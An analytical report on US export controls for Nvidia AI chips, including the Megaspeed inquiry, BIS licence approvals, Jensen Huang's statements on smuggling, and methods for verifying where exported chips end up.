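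For a company as large as Nvidia, it also matters whose knowledge counts. A compliance officer in Singapore might be aware of a high probability of diversion while the chief executive in California has never heard of the customer. Export Law Blog points out that neither the EAR's definition of knowledge nor its section on violations explains when a company knows something, or whether any employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

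The EAR's definition of knowledge applies to people who export or otherwise handle controlled goods, not to the officials who regulate them. If a BIS official overlooks an obvious warning in a licence application, that oversight does not count as knowledge under the EAR, so the definition cannot support a claim that "the government knew".

### The H20 notice

Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), signed on 15 April, contains the clearest evidence of official thinking in any company filing. It reports that the US government told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government said the reason was the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China".

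Nvidia's filing is good evidence that officials had considered the H20 by 9 April, judged that it posed a risk and acted on that judgement. Nvidia could expect lawsuits from investors if it misreported the notice, and the government would have noticed any error. However, the reason given in the filing is Nvidia's summary of the notice, which is not public, and the filing doesn't reveal which facts persuaded the officials.

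The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, read much more into the filing. Shortly before the filing, IFP had argued that pending H20 orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent probably broke a rule against supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers. It then added an editor's note stating that the government had informed Nvidia that exporting H20s "violates supercomputer end-use restrictions".

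Nvidia had reported only a risk of future use. Under the supercomputer rule, BIS can require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of such use or diversion, without finding that anyone has broken the rule. A licence requirement is also not a penalty for past sales.

IFP may still have been right about the orders. They came to about 1.3 million chips, worth $16 billion, and by IFP's calculation a data centre with more than roughly 2,700 H20s would count as a supercomputer. The buyers would have needed about 480 data centres to stay below that limit, which is hard to believe because companies like these gain so much from putting chips together.

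IFP's evidence of a past breach is weaker. Tencent may have used H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model, and IFP calculated that this would have taken at least four months on a cluster below the limit. That is long for a training run but not impossible. IFP called the breach likely but accepted that the chips might all be in smaller clusters. Nvidia's filing does not show that officials had examined the Tencent evidence, let alone agreed with it.

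A reader could easily connect IFP's claim about Tencent with the government's notice, because news stories presented them together. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report on Fidelity's website, quotes the claim directly before describing the notice. Nvidia declined to comment beyond its filing.

The notice also changed Nvidia's legal position. The supercomputer rule applies only when an exporter has knowledge of the forbidden use, and IFP had suggested that BIS could give Nvidia that knowledge by sending it a letter about the warning signs. After the 9 April notice, Nvidia could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

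Later events fit a judgement about risk better than a finding of violation. In August 2025 BIS approved H20 sales to China in return for a share of the proceeds, so the "indefinite" licence requirement had blocked sales for only about four months. Officials may have decided that the risk was smaller than they had thought, or that it was worth taking. In its filing, Nvidia had warned investors about this kind of change by listing statements about the government's intentions among those that might turn out wrong.

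Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it no longer had a use for, and eventually recorded $4.5 billion. The amount doesn't measure how dangerous officials thought the chip was.

### The official Megaspeed chronology

In a joint statement dated 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department and the US Department of Justice gave the government's account of the Megaspeed inquiry, placing the main events in 2024, May 2025 and June 2025. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since told lawmakers that US authorities sought records about Megaspeed late in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026), but he did not identify the authorities involved. The table sets these dates beside what Nvidia was telling investors.

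| Date | The inquiry | Nvidia's reports to investors |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce notices suspicious activity and opens an inquiry | — |
| Late 2024 | A US authority seeks records about Megaspeed (Teter's account) | — |
| February 2025 | — | $23.7 billion of the year's revenue billed to Singapore, with shipments there below 2% of revenue |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | $4.5 billion charge for the H20 |
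| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS and Singaporean officials check the company in person and interview Alice Huang | — |
| August 2025 | — | $10.1 billion of the quarter's revenue billed to Singapore; 99% of the controlled data-centre computing revenue within it from US-based customers |

If the 2024 request went to Nvidia, as Teter's account suggests, the company had a reason to examine Megaspeed about six months before it stopped selling to it. Megaspeed completed most of its purchases between those two events, in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. An exporter would find a request for records hard to ignore under the EAR's definition of knowledge, although the request itself isn't evidence that the customer has done anything wrong.

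The same dates show that Commerce already had an open inquiry while tens of thousands of Blackwell chips were on their way to Megaspeed. The joint statement doesn't explain why officials didn't stop the shipments. They may have lacked the evidence to do so, or the legal means, since a company without a Chinese parent generally needed no licence to receive these chips in Malaysia. They may also have let the deliveries continue while they investigated.

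The departments' statement also leaves out the September 2024 visit, when a BIS official found unopened Nvidia products in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre, and it doesn't explain why the Justice Department took over. The departments wrote it to rebut what they called inaccurate reporting, and it praises Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Attorney General Todd Blanche by name. Its dates are more trustworthy than its praise, because Nvidia and the Singaporean police can contradict a wrong date.

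Nvidia's August report could easily give readers false reassurance about Singapore. Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia's explanation that goods billed to Singapore are "almost always shipped elsewhere", along with the figure that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled computing revenue billed there. If that figure is correct, customers based elsewhere accounted for at most about $100 million that quarter. But Megaspeed bought most of its servers from Aivres, which is based in California. Nvidia sold the chips in those servers to an American company, so the 99% figure could be accurate while Megaspeed received billions of dollars of hardware.

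No disclosure rule would have required Nvidia to name Megaspeed. Even the full $4.6 billion that Bloomberg counted over almost three years equals 1.3% of Nvidia's combined revenue for fiscal 2025 and 2026, far below the 10% threshold for reporting a large customer.

### How little silence proves

Suppose a researcher finds no mention of Megaspeed in Nvidia's reports for 2025 and wants to know whether US officials had already concluded that its chips were going to China. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives an idea of how much weight to put on this absence.

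The researcher starts with a 30% probability that officials knew. If they didn't know, the reports would certainly have been silent about it. If they did know, the reports would very probably have been silent too, because investigators don't announce what they have found and Nvidia might not have heard. Say that silence was 95% likely in that case. Then:

P(officials knew, given silence) = (0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.285 ÷ 0.985 ≈ 0.29

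The probability falls from 30% to 29%. The result depends mainly on how likely silence was if officials knew:

| Chance of silence if officials knew | Probability that they knew, after silence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 29% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 4% |

Silence would be informative only if someone had a duty to disclose, as in the last row. Four silent reports would lower the probability to 26% if they were independent, but the same lawyers write all four and have the same reasons for leaving things out, so the actual drop would be smaller.

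The 95% assumption looks reasonable for this case. In November 2026, about two years into the inquiry, the two departments wrote that they don't typically comment on continuing investigations. Anyone who had taken the lack of an announcement in early 2025 as a sign that the US government had no suspicions would have been wrong. A statement that an inquiry exists is far more informative than silence, because Nvidia would hardly have reported one that didn't exist.

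### Why BIS approved buyers with empty offices

Outsiders can learn more from a licence than from government silence, because an official had to decide to grant it. Before any H200s could go to China, the Commerce Department had to check the companies involved for national security risks. New Matrix, a Beijing company, passed that check early in 2026, according to *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish translation of a New York Times article by Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026).

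When reporters went to New Matrix's registered address, they found an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the article, adds that the building's directory didn't list the company and the property managers had no record of it. Chinese corporate records connect two of New Matrix's main owners to companies linked to Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road.

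In September, the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at Maginfra, another approved company, which analysts link to Inspur. It also reported that other approved companies, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, have ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers.

BIS had approved New Matrix to build H200s into servers, though some accounts describe the two companies with empty offices as buyers of the chips. An assembler passes the chips on, so its licence file should name somebody else as the end user. An assembler also needs a factory, but New Matrix could have one away from its empty registered office or pay another company to do the work.

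BIS could have approved such companies because it didn't know about the problems, didn't look hard enough, or knew and accepted the risk.

BIS could plausibly have been unaware of the empty office. Reporters visited months after the approval, and BIS can't freely inspect addresses in Beijing. If BIS approved New Matrix by May, the company was at most about 11 months old at the time, and a new company may register an address before it moves in. It is less plausible that BIS was unaware of the Wise Road connection, because a reviewer needed only to look up the company's owners in the corporate records where journalists found the link.

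Weak checks therefore seem more likely for New Matrix. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House's National Security Council, told The New York Times she doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing the necessary due diligence. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressured staff to speed up the approvals. If that is true, staff would have had less time to trace owners, which could explain weak checks.

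A BIS spokesman told The New York Times that the bureau carefully reviews every application for national security risks. He also cited $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement officers in 2026. Those figures concern enforcement after the fact, so they aren't evidence about how BIS checks applicants, which critics have questioned.

For the largest buyers, the only plausible explanation for the approvals is that BIS knew the risk and accepted it. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Pentagon had put Tencent on its public list of alleged Chinese military companies in January 2025, and BIS officials must have known this. The list doesn't in itself prohibit exports, and the officials evidently considered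 the sales acceptable under conditions such as independent testing and a cap on volume.

Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the Pentagon added some of the other buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. A reader who compares the approvals with the 2026 list could therefore wrongly accuse officials of ignoring listings that didn't yet exist.

Overall, BIS cleared about 26% of the 3.4 million chips that sellers had asked to send, which also suggests that it did not approve everything. But some of the remaining applications may have been awaiting a decision, so the refusal rate could be much lower than 74%.

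The House Foreign Affairs Committee contends that Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with sales. If the applications named those companies, BIS had their names, but officials may not have recognised them as fronts. That description is the committee's own, from November 2026. The reviewers' notes on New Matrix would be better evidence, because a mention of Wise Road would show that somebody understood the connection and BIS approved the company anyway, while no mention would show that the check was poor.

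Even when officials are fully informed, their approval is limited evidence of intent. A licence to sell chips to Tencent shows that officials intended Tencent to receive them. They may have foreseen that some of the computing power could help the Chinese military and accepted that risk without wanting it to happen.

### Jensen Huang's two accounts of smuggling

In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, and said that buyers monitor themselves carefully. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) contrasts these remarks with his Senate testimony in December 2026. By then he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", and he described a vast supply chain with "sources of leakages". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) also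 reports the smuggling remark.

The change doesn't prove that he was lying in 2025. He could have sincerely doubted the early reports, then changed his mind after a Texas businessman pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips, prosecutors charged people connected with Supermicro, and journalists compared Megaspeed's imports with what visitors had seen.

Huang's first statement was still wrong when he made it. In 2024, C4ADS had already identified 12 Chinese state-affiliated organisations buying restricted Nvidia chips. Huang might have meant that there was no proof of diverted Blackwell systems, but his words were much broader. His argument about weight is also weak, because freight companies move two-tonne loads every day and smugglers can ship the boards without the rack. Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in the same month that Huang spoke, but the joint statement doesn't give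 the day, so it is unclear whether the request came first.

His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is more careful. He says that, as far as he is aware, Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". He adds that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Both statements could be true even if Nvidia legally had knowledge of diversion, because the EAR count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. An employee might have strongly suspected a customer, avoided asking, and never formed a belief.

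The word "sold" is also ambiguous. Megaspeed obtained most of its servers from Aivres, so a lawyer could argue that Nvidia had sold those chips to Aivres rather than to Megaspeed. Lying to Congress is a crime, so the testimony deserves more weight than a remark to reporters, but proving that somebody misstated his own beliefs is very hard.

Caro argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never had to ask where its chips went. This reasonably describes a company that for decades sold mostly uncontrolled products through distributors. Not asking was ordinary commerce until warning signs appeared. After that, it could be deliberate avoidance of facts, which the EAR treat as evidence of knowledge.

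In March 2026 Senator Warren and the Republican Senator Jim Banks asked Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled the officials who granted Nvidia's licences for China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

The official chronology makes this less likely than it seemed in March. Commerce had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024 and didn't need Nvidia's chief executive to tell it whether diversion was a risk. But different parts of BIS handle investigations and licences, so the staff who reviewed H200 applications may not have known what their colleagues had found.

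### Claims that rest on unnamed officials

Many of the most serious claims about the government's conduct come from unnamed sources. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) separates these claims from the documented events. The table adds The Information's report on the H200.

| Claim | Source | Response on the record |
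|---|---|---|
| Kessler pressured staff to approve H200 sales faster | Three people, to The Information | BIS says it reviews all applications carefully |
| In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS officials about Megaspeed and said that Kessler had given permission | A Commerce official, to The New York Times | Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book" |
| Commerce paused its Megaspeed work at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed sources, to The New York Times | The joint statement confirms that Justice took the lead, but not a request to pause |
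| Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, briefed President Trump in May 2026 about Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent | People with knowledge and a US official, to The New York Times | Trump: "I didn't hear about it then" |

Outsiders can't judge how close the unnamed source was to the events, or whether two newspapers spoke to the same person. The source can still be right, and officials who discuss an open investigation often have good reason to hide their names. The emails of August 2025 should be the easiest part to check, because they would exist in the files of both Nvidia and BIS. The same official said that BIS staff declined a meeting and that Kessler told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book". If so, the episode shows that Nvidia sought access to the investigators, but not that it got special treatment.

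The only hint of delay from a named source is Trump's remark about Lutnick on 16 November 2026 that "he might have delayed it". The remark is too vague to establish what Lutnick did or why, and Trump may have been speculating. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and Mollman and Feldman report that the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't come voluntarily.

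### Does the Chinese state direct the buying?

Outsiders know even less about the Chinese government's decisions. Chinese companies don't report official instructions to investors, so analysts infer state direction from shareholdings, military tenders and executives' careers. Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest.

State shareholdings are easy to find, but they are weak evidence that a company buys chips on the state's instructions. Public money is common in Chinese technology companies, including many that simply want to make a profit. For example, a state-controlled company has a stake in the distributor VSTECS, local government funds own Rithmax, and the owners of 7Road include central and local government bodies. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 60% of companies that buy chips on the state's instructions have a state shareholder, and that 30% of other companies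 do too. If an analyst starts with a 5% probability that a company is acting on instructions, finding a state shareholder raises it to just under 10%.

The size and source of the stake also matter. A city fund that owns 8% of a server maker may want jobs and tax revenue for the city. A ministry appointing the company's directors or paying for a particular purchase would be stronger evidence of government knowledge or intent.

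Military tenders are much stronger evidence of government intent, because a state body writes them. When a PLA laboratory asks for sixteen H100s, it shows directly that part of the Chinese state wants American chips. Tenders show less about smuggling, because a unit can specify a chip without asking how the supplier will get it into the country. The supplier may break American law for its own profit while the unit avoids learning about it. Tenders also can't show that ByteDance or Alibaba rents servers in Malaysia on anyone's orders, since both companies have obvious commercial reasons to do so.

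An executive's military education, such as the naval-college degree of Yuxing's chief executive, is the weakest evidence of the three, because former officers and military graduates work throughout Chinese business, as they do in American business. A current military post, a defence contract or a payment would be much better evidence of state direction.

The most direct allegation of state involvement concerns Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. The New York Times, again citing unnamed people, reports that US officials concluded she was working for China's Ministry of State Security. The US government has not released the evidence or charged her. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified that he did not believe she was a spy and that the government never warned him about her. Even if the officials are right, the ministry might have been interested in her access to Jensen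 Huang and had nothing to do with Megaspeed's purchases.

Some evidence points against a central plan to acquire as many American chips as possible. Nvidia says that China strictly limits imports of the H200 in favour of domestic chips. Times of AI, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November 2026, which fits that account. A government directing companies to get as many Nvidia chips as possible would be unlikely to hold up the ones they could import legally.

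The import limits and the military tenders are compatible if different parts of the state want different things. Economic officials may want companies to buy from Huawei, while a laboratory may want whichever chips run its software best. The public evidence therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that PLA units and military-linked universities deliberately sought restricted American chips. It doesn't establish that China's leaders organised the smuggling or the renting of servers abroad.

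American export controls mostly don't require anyone to establish what a government knew or intended, because neither the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies nor the Entity List depends on proof of who gave the orders.

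## How the evidence feeds into export-control decisions

BIS can put a company on the Entity List, refuse a licence, inspect a data centre or write a new rule without proving that anyone smuggled a chip. Company records can be strong enough for these decisions, though they are often too weak for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that somebody wilfully broke the law.

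| Decision | What officials must establish | What public records can supply |
|---|---|---|
| List a company | Reasonable cause to believe it is involved in harmful activity or poses a significant risk | Owners, shared addresses, contracts with listed organisations |
| Refuse a licence | No fixed level of proof; the applicant needs BIS's approval | The buyer's parent, its size, its links to military suppliers |
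| Inspect a site | No finding of wrongdoing, but officials need access | The address, the power supply, the number of chips to expect |
| Change a rule | A general problem, with no finding about any one company | Similar arrangements across many companies |

Some reasons for listing a company are visible only to officials. *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes one batch of additions from six countries. BIS's reasons included supplying Chinese companies already on the list and misleading officials during end-use checks, in which inspectors visit a buyer to see whether the goods are there. An outsider might find the supply contracts in tenders but would not see how a company behaved during a visit.

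A licence applicant has to persuade the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so doubts should count against the applicant. How much they count depends on the review policy, which BIS relaxed for the H200 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The corporate records linking New Matrix's owners to Wise Road were reason enough to ask more questions or refuse, even though they wouldn't have been enough to convict anyone.

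Inspections depend on the host country. A bipartisan letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says that visits to check chipmaking equipment in China need Chinese permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and happen under escort. Where access is easier, public records help inspectors choose sites and decide what to look for. For example, if import records suggest that a site has 8,000 B300 chips, it needs about 14 megawatts before cooling, so an electricity contract for 3 megawatts would be a good reason to visit.

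Exporters often have to act on such evidence before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does. In May 2025 BIS published warning signs based on diversion schemes it had identified. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), they include an unknown delivery address, a data centre that can't confirm it has the infrastructure to run the chips, and a customer that shares premises with a restricted company. Ignoring a warning sign can count against a seller because the Export Administration Regulations define knowledge broadly.

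### The May 2026 clarification on Chinese parents

On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that the licence requirement still applied to companies with Chinese headquarters or ultimate parents, wherever outside the United States they take delivery.

The requirement dates from 17 November 2023. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the guidance as resolving that uncertainty.

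This makes ownership records more important. Suppose two cloud companies in Malaysia each ordered 500 H200s in June 2026, one owned by a Malaysian family and the other with an ultimate parent headquartered in Shenzhen. The first could generally receive its chips without a licence, but the second's supplier would need one. The shipping documents could be identical except for the buyer's name.

The guidance doesn't explain how to identify a company's headquarters or how large a stake makes another company its parent. A headquarters can be hard to identify when a company is spread out like Yuxing, which has a registered office in Bermuda and places of business in five cities. A parent can also be hard to identify, as with Megaspeed, whose shareholder on paper may not be the person in control.

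When BIS extended the Entity List to majority-owned affiliates in 2025, the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, objected that ownership information is often "incomplete or unobtainable". USCBC (2025) reported that companies were pausing or ending harmless business as a result. It asked BIS to publish an indicative list of affiliates and to protect exporters that had made commercially reasonable checks. Both requests seem sensible, though exporters might check only the published list and look no further.

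Journalists may have helped prompt the May guidance, but the evidence is thin. BTW Media's *US closes offshore AI chip loophole* says the guidance followed concern about shipments to subsidiaries of Chinese AI companies, including in Malaysia. BIS says only that it had received questions, and it cites no investigation.

The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had, until further notice. It therefore affected new shipments more than clusters already running.

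### Licences for Southeast Asia and Nvidia's halt

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for the new November 2026 licence requirement because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. It also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules.

Ownership still matters in these countries. A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States needs no licence under this part of the rule, as long as the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. On that wording, a Californian company with a Chinese parent could qualify, but the separate requirement for companies with Chinese parents would still apply, so the exporter still has to find out who owns the buyer.

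Data centre operators that were already renting significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. They can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several connected sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", as Morrison Foerster explain. The applications should give BIS a list of who rents the chips, which company filings almost never contain.

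A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia itself ordered the suspension of server deliveries to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). The server makers told customers that Nvidia wouldn't permit their orders to ship, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). If the halt also covers American cloud companies' own data centres, it goes further than the rule does.

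The halt suggests that Nvidia has considerable practical control over servers that other companies build and sell. If Nvidia can stop a delivery, it can also ask where the servers are going, which weakens the argument that a chip designer has no influence after the first sale.

### How Congress uses company evidence

Legislators can get records that journalists can't. For *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained export data from AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. The report covers ordinary chips in Russian weapons, but the method would work for AI chips too.

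Staff compared the four companies' combined exports to countries suspected of passing chips to Russia, before and after the 2022 invasion. Between 2021 and 2023, the number of chips sent to Kazakhstan rose more than 550-fold, and the number sent to Armenia rose nearly 12-fold. Exports to Turkey rose 2.4-fold, and exports to Finland rose 1.2-fold. Exports to Kazakhstan probably started from a very low base, but the war is still the most likely explanation for such a steep rise.

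Exports to China and Hong Kong fell over the same period, even though researchers had repeatedly named them as Russia's two largest continuing sources of chips. Diverted goods are easy to miss in a market that already buys a lot. The same comparison would therefore work badly for AI servers in Malaysia or Singapore, which have many legitimate buyers.

The subcommittee also found that the companies could have acted sooner. In early 2024 BIS gave each of them customs data to check against its distribution records, and all four found risky buyers. The KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, had already used similar data for a public report in June 2023. AMD later found 11 more possible diverters by running a special report in commercial risk software. Texas Instruments asked buyers on its website only to tick a box confirming that they were not military users.

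The House committee's 2026 report on China's AI industry relies more on press reports, court cases and its own earlier investigations than on company disclosures. For example, it compares ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster, worth over $2.5 billion, with the roughly $100 million of hardware that the operator, Aolani Cloud, reportedly had before the deal. A 25-fold expansion is a reason to ask who is paying and who controls the chips, but it isn't evidence of a violation.

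The committee's evidence about DeepSeek is weaker. The Information had reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on several thousand banned Blackwell chips. An unnamed American official then told Reuters that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, and Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was hiring engineers for a data centre there. The hiring makes it more likely that the site is important to DeepSeek, but doesn't show which chips are inside.

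The committee also overstates a gap in the rules. It calls restrictions on using advanced chips through the cloud "non-existent", but lists remote-access controls among the conditions for H200 licences. Its main point was nevertheless correct when it wrote the report, because Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad without a licence.

The committee asked Congress to direct BIS to license cloud access, partly through restrictions on how buyers use exported chips. BIS's November rule does something very similar. The committee also supports the STOP Shells Act, which would write the restrictions on majority-owned affiliates into law. It also wants chief executives to personally certify high-risk licence applications.

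### When a public finding came first

Published findings have come before official action several times, but the order alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

| Public finding | Later official action | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023: the KSE Institute traces chips to Russia with customs data | Early 2024: BIS sends similar data to four chipmakers | The data are similar, but BIS may have started its work independently |
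| October 2024: researchers find a part made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor | January 2025: BIS tightens the checks that chip factories must make on designers | The House committee says the rule addressed this kind of deception |
| October and December 2025: journalists count Megaspeed's imports | November 2026: BIS lists Megaspeed | The Commerce Department had opened its inquiry in 2024 |
| November 2025: *The Wall Street Journal* describes INF Tech's use of chips in Jakarta | November 2026: BIS restricts such rentals and shipments to Indonesia | The rule covers the same kind of arrangement |

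The Huawei case is the most persuasive. TSMC had made nearly three million of the parts for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that passed them to Huawei. BIS issued its rule about three months after the discovery and aimed it at the same weakness, though officials could already have been drafting it.

Several influences on the November 2026 rule are hard to separate. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. BIS published it amid worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense questioning by Congress. Press investigations very probably added to that pressure, but showing that they changed the decision would require drafting papers or testimony from the people who wrote the rule.

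### Verifying the chip's location

Company records can't show where a chip is today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses methods that could be in place within about a year for checking where a chip is, who is using it and for what. BIS, exporters or independent auditors could carry out these checks. The effectiveness ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgement, since nobody has tested the methods against real smugglers.

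| What it verifies | Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Trace a sample of chips through shipping papers | Low | Forged documents |
| Location | Visit the data centre | High | Cost, dummy servers |
| Location | Inspect by live video | Medium | Staged or AI-generated pictures |
| Location | Ask owners to return random chips | High | Swapped serial numbers |
| Location | Measure how quickly a chip replies | High | Doesn't work before installation |
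| End user | Check the customer's owners more thoroughly | Medium | Hidden owners, outdated databases |
| End user | Audit the seller's checks | Medium | Sellers may leave customers out |
| End use | Compare the declared use with the customer's business | Low | Plausible front companies |
| End use | Audit the computing power each customer receives | Medium | Customers can use several providers |

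Even site visits can fail to detect diversion. Prosecutors allege that people connected with Supermicro filled a site with non-working replicas, bearing copied serial-number stickers, of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking visitors' and staff members' credentials in advance and testing whether the machines work.

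Returns of randomly chosen chips would be harder to fake. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a register of chip owners, and each owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a US embassy or similar office. If 10% of a company's chips were missing, 30 random requests would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% were missing, BIS would need about 300 requests for a similar chance.

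Data centres already replace faulty chips, which would limit the disruption from returning chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s, operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year.

The reply-time method relies on a limit set by physics. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

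maximum distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, which stops another machine from answering for it.

A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is near the server measuring the reply. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the owner may have a poor connection or be deliberately delaying the signal. Smugglers could also use unusually fast links to fool a system designed around ordinary internet speeds, or take over one of the measuring servers.

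In Megaspeed's case, this method could have located chips that were running but not those in boxes. It would at least have given Nvidia a list of chips that had never connected, and an inspector could have asked to see them.

### Verifying the user and the use

Exporters checking end users rely on many of the same records as journalists, but they can also demand documents. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, a high-risk customer would name its beneficial owners, directors, facilities and intended use. The exporter would compare those answers with official lists and commercial databases such as WireScreen.

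This check would have caught the easier cases, such as VSTECS, whose annual report identifies its shareholders. It might not have exposed an owner hiding behind James Tan, Megaspeed's shareholder on paper. A false answer would still be useful to investigators as evidence of deception. The check happens before the sale, so the exporter would need to repeat it to detect later changes of ownership.

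End-use checks are weaker. Comparing an order with the customer's business would flag Agencia, the whisky importer that planned to lease 2,400 advanced chips. But companies can enter new industries, and Agencia told investors it was doing so. A smuggler could also pass this check by setting up a front company that calls itself an AI cloud from the start.

Audits of cloud companies would measure how much computing each customer used:

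operations = peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

If 760 H200s, roughly the November rule's threshold, each ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, together they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. They would use 1.6 million chip-hours, more than half of what DeepSeek reported for training V3.

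The November rule limits the computing capacity available to a customer, so an auditor would also need to record how many chips the customer could use at once. Billing records and server logs should contain this number, but they would not show whether the customer trained a chatbot or ran military simulations. Some dangerous work also needs far less computing power than the threshold.

### Fleet Intelligence

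Nvidia has begun to use some of these ideas. In his Senate testimony, Huang said that Nvidia had developed and deployed technology called Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He didn't explain how it works or how many chips use it.

Avellar and Grunewald describe Nvidia software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, with Blackwell chips due to get it first. Nvidia announced the software as an optional tool for managing data centres. Fleet Intelligence is probably the same product or a later version.

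The software will work best on honest companies if customers can choose whether to install it. A smuggler wouldn't install it, and Nvidia couldn't treat a missing signal as suspicious if many legitimate customers hadn't installed it either. Making the software a condition of sale or of an export licence would change this. The Chip Security Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, would make the Commerce Department require location verification on exported AI chips.

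Nvidia would also hold the results. Its reassuring statements about Megaspeed give outsiders reason to want BIS or an auditor to see the data as well. Huang told senators that Nvidia would share information with the government and that it had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. Its board has also set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

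### Making companies report destinations and owners

Congress could require chip companies to publish where they deliver controlled chips and where the buyers' ultimate owners are. It created a similar requirement for Iran in 2012. Section 13(r) of the Securities Exchange Act requires companies that report to the SEC to disclose certain dealings that they or their affiliates have with Iran, however small. They must report the revenue and profit from these dealings and whether they plan to continue them.

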